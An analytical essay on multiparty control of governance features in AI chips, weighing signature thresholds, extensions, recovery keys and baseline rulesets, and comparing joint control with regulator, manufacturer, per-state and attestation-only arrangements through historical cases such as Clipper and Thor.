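Under the flexHEG configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose for treaties, every signer must approve a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the current ones. A set of rules might last three months, and chips lock down if nobody extends or replaces it before it expires.

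Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, are the signers. The chips follow ruleset 5, which expires on 30 June, and A proposes a stricter ruleset 6.

| Signatures by 30 June | What the chips do on 1 July |
|---|---|
| A, B and C sign ruleset 6 | They follow ruleset 6 |
| A and B sign ruleset 6 and also extend ruleset 5 | They follow ruleset 5 until 30 September |
| A and B sign only ruleset 6 | They stop |
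| Only A signs an extension of ruleset 5 | They stop |

If C refuses to sign anything, it can prevent the rules from changing but can't stop the chips by itself. However, A and B have to sign an extension of ruleset 5 separately, because their signatures on ruleset 6 don't count towards it. The chips would stop if both blocs kept negotiating over the new rules until midnight without extending the old ones.

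C's refusal also leaves no margin for accidents, because A and B must now both sign every extension. If each party has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the risk that a renewal fails rises from 2.8% to 19%. Over four quarterly renewals, the chance of at least one failure would be about 57%, although starting each renewal early would reduce it.

Suppose B and C agree to refuse all extensions unless A shares its best AI models. A has only one signature, so B and C can stop every chip. They would be hurt too, because their own chips would stop. The threat would be more credible if A owned 600,000 of a million chips and the others 200,000 each, or if B and C had many older chips without governance features. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the danger of such collusion among three blocs. They add that some people might welcome the leverage, because a group could use it to demand a fairer distribution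 of AI's benefits or stricter safety.

B and C have the two signatures needed to extend ruleset 5 for their own chips alone, which would reduce the harm to themselves from carrying out the threat. The chips should therefore reject any extension that names particular chips or owners. B and C could still sign a general extension and give the file only to their own data centres, so the chips should also require proof that the extension appears in a public log. A could then download it from the log and use it.

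### Secret extensions

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a single signature might be enough to extend the current rules. With three blocs, chips would then stop only if all three refused. But C alone could then carry out the trick described earlier, by signing ruleset 6 in public and secretly extending ruleset 5 for its own data centre. If 50,000 chips each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 40% use, C could complete about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations under the old rules in 90 days.

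Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes lockouts easier.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals that stop all chips | Blocs needed for a secret extension |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | One |
| Two | Two | Two |
| Three | One | Three |

As with other thresholds, having more signers eases the conflict. With five blocs and a threshold of three, it would take three blocs either to lock the chips or to cheat.

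Attestation and rollback protection would make a secret extension harder to hide. C would have to keep the chips in its secret data centre from ever installing ruleset 6, and would need an excuse for their missing reports.

Another safeguard is Aarne and Petrie's signing device, which numbers its messages and refuses to sign conflicting ones. Suppose C's device signs ruleset 6 as number 41, with a start date of 1 July. If C then asks it to extend ruleset 5 until September, the device refuses because the dates overlap. If C had secretly signed the extension first, as number 40, the device would refuse when C tried to sign ruleset 6 in public, and C would have to explain why.

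This depends on the device holding the only usable copy of the key. A backup device would have no record of what the main one had signed, so C could sign ruleset 6 with one and the secret extension with the other. Banning backups would prevent that, but then every broken device would mean a lost key. One compromise is to let the backup sign only a request for a new key.

The hash-based LMS scheme already numbers its signatures, because each one includes the position of the one-time key that produced it. If C's public signatures jumped from 39 to 41, the others could ask what happened to number 40. The gap wouldn't prove anything, since a careful signer may skip a number after a power cut. A log requirement is stronger because it makes an unpublished extension useless even if C has a second copy of its key. But with this requirement, chips can't receive a genuine extension while too few logs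 are working.

### Recovery keys and falling thresholds

A recovery key is a spare key that the signers can use when an ordinary one is missing. Its effect on security depends on what the chips allow it to do. Suppose activation normally needs four of five signatures, but a neutral country holds a recovery key that can approve any message by itself. That country could then activate the features alone, and if its key has the same 5% chance of misuse as each of the others, the chance of an unauthorised approval rises from 0.003% to about 5%.

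It would be safer if the recovery key could only replace one signer's key. A thief who stole it could then gain control of one signer's key but would still need three others to activate anything. Under the same assumptions, the chance of an unauthorised approval would be about 0.009%, provided the recovery key could replace only one signer's key before the signers reviewed its use.

The chip can also add a waiting period of, say, 90 days, during which the existing key can cancel its own replacement. This helps distinguish a lost key from a refusal, because a signer that has lost its key can't cancel the replacement, while one that merely disagrees can cancel it and keep its seat. The chip's owner might block a cancellation from reaching the chip, so the chip would need a certificate from the public logs, issued after the 90 days, showing that no cancellation had arrived.

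Someone who has stolen a signer's key can also cancel, and so can a liquidator who finds a bankrupt company's key. In those cases the remaining signers would have to use the ordinary procedure for changing the list. If too few remain to do that, a recovery key with these limits can't help them.

Another way to deal with lost keys is to let the threshold fall over time. A chip might require four of five signatures at first, three after 30 days without an approval, and two after 60. The table uses the earlier assumptions that each key has a 5% chance of being misused and a 10% chance of being absent.

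| Rule in force | Unauthorised approval | Blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |

The table understates the risk because an attacker can cause the delay. Someone with two stolen keys could disable other signers' devices and wait 60 days. A chip's owner could cause the delay more easily by blocking genuine messages to the chip until its threshold fell. Two signers who had lost a vote could hold back their signatures until they could win it without the others.

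Falling thresholds are therefore a poor way to approve new restrictions. They are less dangerous for extending an existing licence, because the chips then continue to run under rules that every signer once accepted. Even then, they would weaken a treaty that relied on refusing licences to violators, because a violator with two allies among the five signers could wait 60 days and have its chips working again.

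### When an authorisation runs out

Designers still have to decide what a chip does if no valid message arrives. ICANN could safely postpone the first change of the internet's root key because the old key kept working. A chip could likewise keep its current rules until the signers agree on new ones. But then an owner could keep a ruleset with a known flaw indefinitely by never installing its replacement, which is why the flexHEG configuration makes rules expire.

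Stopping the chip at expiry gives owners the strongest reason to update, but gives the most power to signers who refuse to sign. If the treaty collapsed and no signers remained, the chips would stop permanently. Letting the feature become dormant again would protect owners from that outcome, but a violator with enough allies could escape the rules by waiting. Automatic expiry leaves the conflict between these parties in place and determines which of them benefits when the signers fail to agree.

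A baseline ruleset lies between these two choices. When a chip's authorisation expires, the chip still permits a limited set of uses that the signers can't take away. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights and describe two kinds of permitted use. Chips in a small cluster could run anything, on the grounds that malicious actors can probably get that much computing power elsewhere. Larger clusters could run only workloads that authorities had irrevocably approved, such as an AI model with specific safeguards or a commonly used scientific simulation.

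If the baseline permits clusters of 1,000 chips, and each chip runs at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a cluster would need almost eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A hospital or small business could keep operating during a deadlock, but a company training a frontier model would have to stop.

The limit works only if a chip can determine how large its cluster is. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which the operator first declares which chips may exchange data. Each chip's guarantee processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the chips on that list, and encrypts its outgoing data with the session key, so chips outside the list can't read the data. One version requests permission and the other chips' public keys from an external governance body. That version would be useless as a fallback, since the governance body might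 itself be deadlocked. The other version looks up the keys in a locally stored table, which the manufacturer would typically supply.

The chips must also limit the data leaving the whole cluster, as Petrie and colleagues point out. Otherwise an owner could divide 100,000 chips into 100 permitted clusters and have them exchange results over ordinary network links. If researchers found ways to train models with less communication, a limit that was safe in 2028 might be too high by 2033.

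As with other permanent limits, the signers couldn't reliably force owners to install a correction. Irrevocable approval of an AI model has the same drawback, because people may discover dangerous uses long after its release. Such approval should therefore need at least as many signatures as a change to the ordinary rules. Petrie and colleagues also warn against letting individual states approve their own workloads, which could undermine the international rules.

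Despite these problems, a good baseline would reduce the need for many other remedies. Aarne and Petrie think that if it permitted most uses other than AI research and development, the chips might not need a separate rule for extensions. Signers that refused to cooperate could then delay research without shutting down everyone's existing services. But they think a baseline would be very difficult to build into early flexHEG devices, so designers might have to add it later. Until then, the first jointly controlled chips would need extensions.

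### When the refusing state is no longer bound

Suppose C is the cheating state described earlier, and has found a firmware flaw that lets it ignore the rules on all its chips. Physical tampering would be slow and laborious, but Aarne and Petrie can't rule out a software flaw that would let a state bypass the rules on large numbers of chips very quickly. A and B discover the flaw and propose a repair, but the rules require all three blocs to approve new firmware, and C refuses.

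If extensions also needed all three signatures, C could let the current rules expire, which would stop A's and B's chips while C's kept running. Letting a majority extend the rules prevents this. A and B can keep their chips running, but they still can't install the repair, and the limits still restrict their chips but not C's. They could try to exploit the flaw themselves, but Aarne and Petrie point out that this could take some time, because C may have spent years developing its method in secret.

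Aarne and Petrie's model of a two-player race helps show why the right to refuse matters. In the model, continued cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, the expected value of cheating is U × (1 − p) × w. Cooperation is stable as long as this is less than 1.

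They use U = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as an example, which makes cheating worthwhile only if w is above about 0.74. If the victim can respond quickly, w may be close to 0.5, and cheating is worth only 0.675. Suppose that C's power to stop its rivals' chips raised w to 0.9. Cheating would then be worth 1.215, so a state that had no reason to cheat under other voting rules might have one under unanimity. (The model implies that cooperation is stable whatever the value of w if p is greater than 1 − 1/U, or one third in this example. Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

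These values are guesses, and the result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Aarne and Petrie also call the model simplistic, but it does support giving A and B some way to act without C. At least three methods could allow this, but each has a serious weakness.

A smaller quorum, such as two of three parties, could approve security repairs. But a chip can't determine whether new firmware only repairs a flaw or also adds a restriction, so two parties could use this route to impose rules on the third. Reproducible builds and published source code would let outsiders judge the repair, but the chip would accept the two signatures even if outsiders objected.

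A and B could instead remove C from the list of signers. This requires a rule that lets two blocs expel the third, which they could also use against a bloc that had done nothing wrong. C may have refused because it believes that the repair contains a back door. The chips can't verify either that claim or the accusation that C is cheating.

The remaining option is to let any two blocs suspend the restrictions on everyone's chips. A and B would no longer be bound by rules that C ignored, and C would lose much of its advantage. However, any two blocs could then end the agreement whenever they wanted, and suspension could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Requiring 30 days' notice in the public logs would leave some time to negotiate, but it would also give C another 30 days' lead.

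For three rival blocs, suspension is probably the least bad of these options. It doesn't let two of them impose new rules on the third, and knowing that the other two can use it gives C less reason to cheat. It also suits metering and licensing better than it suits attestation, which the blocs would want to keep running to see what the others did next.

### The case for a veto

Aarne and Petrie also present an argument for letting one bloc hold up everyone else, which this discussion has so far treated as a fault. If advanced AI could affect all of humanity, and perhaps threaten its existence, it may be reasonable to require every major party's consent before development continues. On this view, if one bloc refuses to renew the chips' authorisation because it thinks the next generation of models is too dangerous, the resulting pause is an intended function of the system.

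There is a good argument for this if the alternative is letting the boldest government decide for everyone. If a bloc wrongly delays a new model for a year, others can partly make up the loss later, but if it wrongly permits a catastrophic model, there may be nobody able to correct the mistake.

The argument is weaker if a veto also stops chips that run hospitals, banks and communications. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing AI systems would follow a baseline ruleset. This division may be hard to enforce, because developers also use the output of existing models to train new ones. A baseline that let a data centre run an approved model without limit could contribute to the research that the veto was meant to pause.

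A party with a veto can also demand concessions in exchange for its consent. A bloc could withhold consent because it fears a catastrophe, or because it wants cheaper chips and access to a rival's models, and it would give the same public reasons in either case. A pause on governed chips also helps any state with a large stock of chips outside the agreement. A veto over frontier development is easiest to defend when the parties have already counted the chips outside the agreement, and when a bloc that refuses consent must also stop its own research.

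## Comparing joint control with the alternatives

Joint control needs elaborate rules for refusals, lost keys and expiry, so it is worth using only if it offers something that simpler arrangements can't. One regulator could instead hold the activation key under a court's supervision, or the manufacturer could hold it under a contract with the buyer. Each state could hold the key for chips on its territory. Or the chips could provide attestation only, so that no key could restrict them.

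| Arrangement | Who could activate a restriction alone | Speed | Burden | Risk of deadlock | Likely objection from a distrustful foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control, 4-of-5 | Nobody, if the signers are independent | Months, or hours with preparation | Five sets of keys and staff | Moderate | The hardware may have another control |
| Regulator's key, court supervision | The regulator | Hours to weeks | One set of keys, plus hearings | Low | The regulator and the court belong to the same state |
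| Manufacturer's key, contract | The company, or a government that compels it | Hours | Lowest | Low while the company exists | The company's home state can override the contract |
| A key for each state | Each state, for its own chips | Hours | One set of keys per state | Low | Little, if the buyer trusts its own government |
| Attestation only | Nobody | Quick evidence, slow penalties | Reports and inspections | None over stopping chips | Reports may reveal too much |

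### A regulator's key and the codes on nuclear weapons

A law could require the regulator to get a court order before signing an activation message. But the chip checks only the signature, so an official with access to the key could activate the feature without an order. To prevent this, the court could hold a second key, and the chip could require both signatures. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the chance of misuse would fall from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of blockage would rise from 10% to 19%.

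The 0.25% figure depends on the court judging independently. If the court hears only the regulator's side, in secret, it may rarely find a reason to refuse. A domestic chip owner could at least appeal, and voters could change the law. But a foreign buyer who fears the state itself gains little protection when the second signature comes from another institution of that state.

Permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, are the best-known example of codes held within a single state's chain of command. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all US nuclear weapons dispersed to NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described an electromechanical lock that kept a weapon from working until a preset number was entered.

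Wiesner listed four possible aims for the lock, from easiest to hardest: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of US control, preventing unauthorised use by US or allied troops in a crisis, and making a seized weapon useless. He thought the last aim would need weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Sastry and colleagues cite the coded locks on US nuclear weapons as a precedent for multiparty control, but the people who had to cooperate all worked for one government. US commanders could keep the unlocking code at any level of command, and in an emergency they could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. Wiesner pointed out that releasing it would return both readiness and control to what they were before the locks were installed.

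The locks reassured Washington more than its allies. One purpose was to stop an ally from seizing a weapon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Italy wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, which a code known only to Americans couldn't provide. Such codes are a good model for how one signer could stop its own staff from acting alone, but they do little to persuade another state that the signer will behave well.

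Activating a dormant governance feature is also a different technical problem from unlocking a weapon, because the feature has to turn on even if the chip's owner tries to keep it off. A weapon lock only has to stop the holder from switching the weapon on, and the weapon stays unusable if the code never arrives.

### The Clipper chip and its two agencies

With the Clipper chip, the US government tried to win trust by splitting each key between two of its own agencies. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police listen with legal authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government ones, designed the chip's secret cipher, Skipjack. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, held one component of each chip's unique 80-bit key, and a division of the Treasury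 held the other.

If the key to be split were 1011, for example, NIST might hold 0110 and the Treasury 1101. Writing 1 where the two numbers differ and 0 where they match gives 1011. Either number alone is compatible with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the real one.

With each call, the chip sent a field containing its serial number, a checksum, and the call's encryption key, which was encrypted with the chip's own key. Police would open the field with a separate key, common to all Clipper chips, and read the serial number. They would then get the two components of the chip's key from the agencies and combine them. The combined key could unlock any call made with that chip, so splitting it between two agencies gave no further protection once police had both components.

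Critics didn't accept the agencies as independent, because both belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. Courts issued wiretap orders but held no component of the key. The agencies would release their components once investigators certified that they had legal authority. Under the Justice Department's procedures, breaking these rules would not give a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence.

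Critics also objected that the cipher was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it for a back door. Five cryptographers reviewed it at the government's invitation and found no significant weakness, but everyone else had to trust their findings. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, a 1994 paper by Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a practical flaw in the standard. The checksum had only 16 bits, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still have strong encryption, but the field would be useless to the police. An AI chip's owner would want much the same result, a chip that works at full speed without its governance feature.

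The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Few private customers bought the phones, and by 1996 the project had effectively failed.

Clipper formally had a 2-of-2 rule, but its critics thought one party held both components. A list of signers that includes three ministries of one government has the same problem. Clipper is weaker evidence of how buyers would respond to truly independent key holders, because many people opposed any government access to their calls and free encryption software was available. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer substitutes.

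### The manufacturer's key under contract

Letting the manufacturer alone hold the key would cost the least, because it already guards a key for its firmware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes chip licences that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The report also notes that governments could mandate the necessary features without using them immediately. Features could therefore stay dormant without joint control.

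The contract could promise the buyer advance notice, independent arbitration and a penalty for wrongful activation. If the penalty were the full price of $30,000 a chip, wrongly restricting 100,000 chips would cost the manufacturer $3 billion. The company would also lose future sales. These consequences would restrain a company acting on its own initiative, but they only punish an activation after it has happened.

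They do much less to restrain the company's government. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI by producing signed software that would weaken the security of an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the Justice Department dropped the case in March after the FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel such a signature. A foreign chip buyer would have to assume that a future court might allow it, or that the order might be secret.

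Joint activation offers no more protection than this if the manufacturer can still replace the code that counts the signatures.

### A key for each state, and the Thor missiles

Aarne and Petrie describe a licence for each device, signed by the government of the place where the owner will use it. That government could restrict chips on its territory without asking anyone else, but it can already do that by sending police to a data centre. Other states could not use this key to shut down the country's hospitals or laboratories. A government that distrusts foreign signers would find this the most acceptable arrangement that includes a key for restricting chips.

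Suppose five states each hold the key for a fifth of the world's chips, and each has an independent 5% chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one misuses its key is about 23%, but each misuse would affect only a fifth of the chips. On average, 5% of the chips would be affected, the same as if one authority with a 5% chance of misuse held the key for all of them.

The main weakness of giving each state sole control over its own chips is that a state can exempt itself. If a treaty limits state A's training runs and only A can activate metering on A's chips, the other members have to rely on A to police itself. The arrangement is better suited to domestic regulation and anti-smuggling efforts. A chip smuggled from A to state B would still need A's licence. A legitimate resale would require A to hand over control, which would give A some leverage over the second-hand market.

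Aarne and Petrie also suggest a region lock, under which a chip stops unless it can show it is close enough to an authorised server. Whoever runs the servers could decide where chips may operate but couldn't single out one device within the area.

Britain and the United States tried something closer to joint control with the Thor missiles. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted up to 60 of these American nuclear missiles. Royal Air Force crews operated them, while American officers had custody of the warheads. A British key started the launch sequence and an American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Each government therefore had a physical veto, and each sent orders through its own chain of command.

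Britain wanted its key partly to answer critics at home. While negotiating, it asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on US bases. This helped the two governments reach an agreement, although the opposition Labour Party still objected to Thor, which it considered a first-strike weapon.

The arrangement also shows how the demand for speed can weaken a safeguard. Early plans kept the warheads in storage until a crisis. Preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours if the warhead came from a central store, 24 hours if it came from the main bases, and 15 minutes if it was already on the missile. The 15-minute option was chosen in May 1960. The US Secretary of State had been asked in a message how the United States could claim exclusive custody of a warhead when its only real control was one of the two firing keys.

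That same year, an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that thinking up ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find faults.

The British and American vetoes were unequal in practice. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles alone, since Thor never had permissive action links. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in a launch. Britain had the stronger veto because it had more people beside the missiles, and the owner of AI chips has the same advantage.

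The fifteen minutes also covered only the time the equipment needed. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of a separate 1958 agreement, describes how that agreement set out the way the two governments would consult before using US nuclear forces in Britain. The head of RAF Bomber Command said that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he found nobody to talk to at either the Air Ministry or US Strategic Air Command, though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. Chip signers who want rules that can change within minutes would also have to know who may decide, and be able to reach them.

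Thor shows that two governments can share control of a machine and still keep it ready for rapid use. But those governments were allies preparing against the same enemy, while the signers of an activation message might be deciding whether to restrict one another.

### Attestation and the stability of agreements

With attestation alone, the chip supplies evidence and people decide how to respond. CNAS describes an owner making a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, that another party can verify without seeing sensitive data. Nobody can stop the chips remotely, so there are no activation votes to block or licence renewals to withhold.

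Penalties have to come from another source, such as the import restrictions Belfield discusses. The threat of losing imports could be a strong incentive, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. But an export ban doesn't affect chips a violator already owns.

Despite this, Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements based on verification may be more stable than binding rules that a quorum can change. They use the two-player model from the discussion of deadlock, in which cooperation is stable as long as the expected value of cheating is lower than the expected value of cooperating.

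They assume that neither side values winning at more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, that both see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that defecting first gives at most about a 75% chance of winning. The exact limit is 0.74, as in the earlier example. (Their main text says "at least" 1.5 times, but their appendix says "at most", and only that fits their formula. If winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to about 0.56.)

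The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie expect the risk to be higher without international coordination, and they also count other catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

Under a verification agreement, a state that detects cheating can abandon the limits immediately, because nothing in its chips enforces them. This keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. Under binding rules, the other state's chips keep enforcing limits that the cheater has learned to evade, so the cheater can build a larger lead. This makes cheating more attractive.

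However, binding rules prevent most cheating, because a state has to get around the chip's restrictions before it can defect. They also reduce the damage if the agreement fails. When a verification agreement collapses, every member can immediately use its large stock of unrestricted chips for forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie recognise this danger and suggest that the fear of it might deter cheating.

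The more stable agreement is therefore not always the safer one. Suppose a verification agreement had a 10% chance of collapsing, and a collapse had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe would be 4%. If binding rules had a 15% chance of collapsing, but a collapse had only a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk would be 3%. These numbers are invented, but the model can't rule out such a case because it measures only the temptation to cheat.

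It also assigns a value of 0 to losing to a rival, the same as to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3, cooperation would remain stable only if a defector's chance of winning were at most about 68%, rather than 74%, so a state with a 70% chance would cheat.

A leading state may not want to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement, and the other assumptions were unchanged, racing would be worth 1.08. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the others offered enough concessions to make cooperation worth more than 1.08. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, although real states might refuse one inspection or quietly research ways around the controls.

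Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which binding rules would be more stable. If breaking the rules even briefly could give a state a decisive advantage, or let it risk catastrophic damage in pursuit of one, other states would have no time to respond, even if verification worked perfectly. In April 2025 they thought this wasn't very plausible, because near-real-time verification would leave a cheater perhaps only hours.

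How reassuring that is depends on how often the chips report. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would complete less than 1% of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in six hours, but a whole run in a month. Monthly reports from offline data centres would therefore fall far short of the assumption. Even hourly reports might not help if the decisive act were using an existing model, which wouldn't require a long training run.

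This argument concerns which feature to activate more than how many parties must approve it. Attestation and metering that only counts fall under verification, while licensing falls under binding rules. A quorum could activate any of them. If the signers accept Aarne and Petrie's reasoning, they should be more willing to share control over features that provide evidence than over one that can turn chips off.

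### What signatures can't show a buyer

Joint signatures would assure a buyer in a rival state that no single government can activate the feature, provided the chip works as documented. But the signature check can't rule out an undocumented way to do the same thing, such as a circuit that responds to a secret command without checking for signatures.

Such a circuit could be very small. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated controls that restrict a chip's internal memory, cutting performance by up to 80% on some AI workloads. The added logic needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. At a few dozen transistors each, that is a few hundred thousand transistors in a chip that may have 80 billion. The design hides the controls from software so that an AI model can't bypass them, which means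 a buyer's software couldn't find them either.

CNAS is right that governance features don't require back doors, but a buyer needs evidence that a particular chip has none. Past suspicions make buyers harder to convince. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect hidden weaknesses to be even harder to find in physical defences, which are less well understood than cryptography.

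One proposed remedy for distrust of the design is an international review in which the designers justify every choice. Rival states could go further and design the parts together from the start, so that each could question anything that seemed to serve a hidden purpose. Either approach would improve trust in the design, but buyers would still need to know that the factory had followed it. Inspectors would have to examine chips chosen from those delivered to the rival state, since a dishonest manufacturer could ship clean chips to everyone else.

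In a third approach, each bloc makes its own version of the security processor, so neither has to trust the other's work. The device runs only when the two processors' outputs match. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

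Requiring the processors' outputs to match would stop one processor from secretly approving a false report or a forbidden computation. It wouldn't stop one bloc from shutting down the other's chips, because a processor that deliberately gave a wrong answer would cause a mismatch and lock the device. If a buyer's main fear is a remote off-switch, adding a second processor could make the problem worse by giving a second government access to one.

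A buyer can reduce the danger by keeping its machines disconnected, which makes it harder to send them a secret command. But licences and firmware updates still have to be loaded, and either could carry a hidden trigger. A trigger is harder to hide in short, fixed-format messages that anyone can read in a public log. Disconnection also doesn't protect against a circuit that acts on a certain date.

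Nobody has offered a jointly controlled AI chip for sale, so any claim about how buyers would react is a guess. Buyers who already trust the manufacturer and its government may see little need for the extra signatures. Buyers who doubt that the chip matches its published design will not find them sufficient. The signatures would matter most to buyers who believe the chip matches its design but worry that a future government might order the manufacturer to activate a governance feature.

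Buyers may also accept a chip they don't fully trust if they can't get one otherwise. CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to export markets if they build in specified security features. That could get governance features into countries that would otherwise refuse them, but a state that buys under such pressure has a strong reason to develop its own chips and stop depending on the signers.
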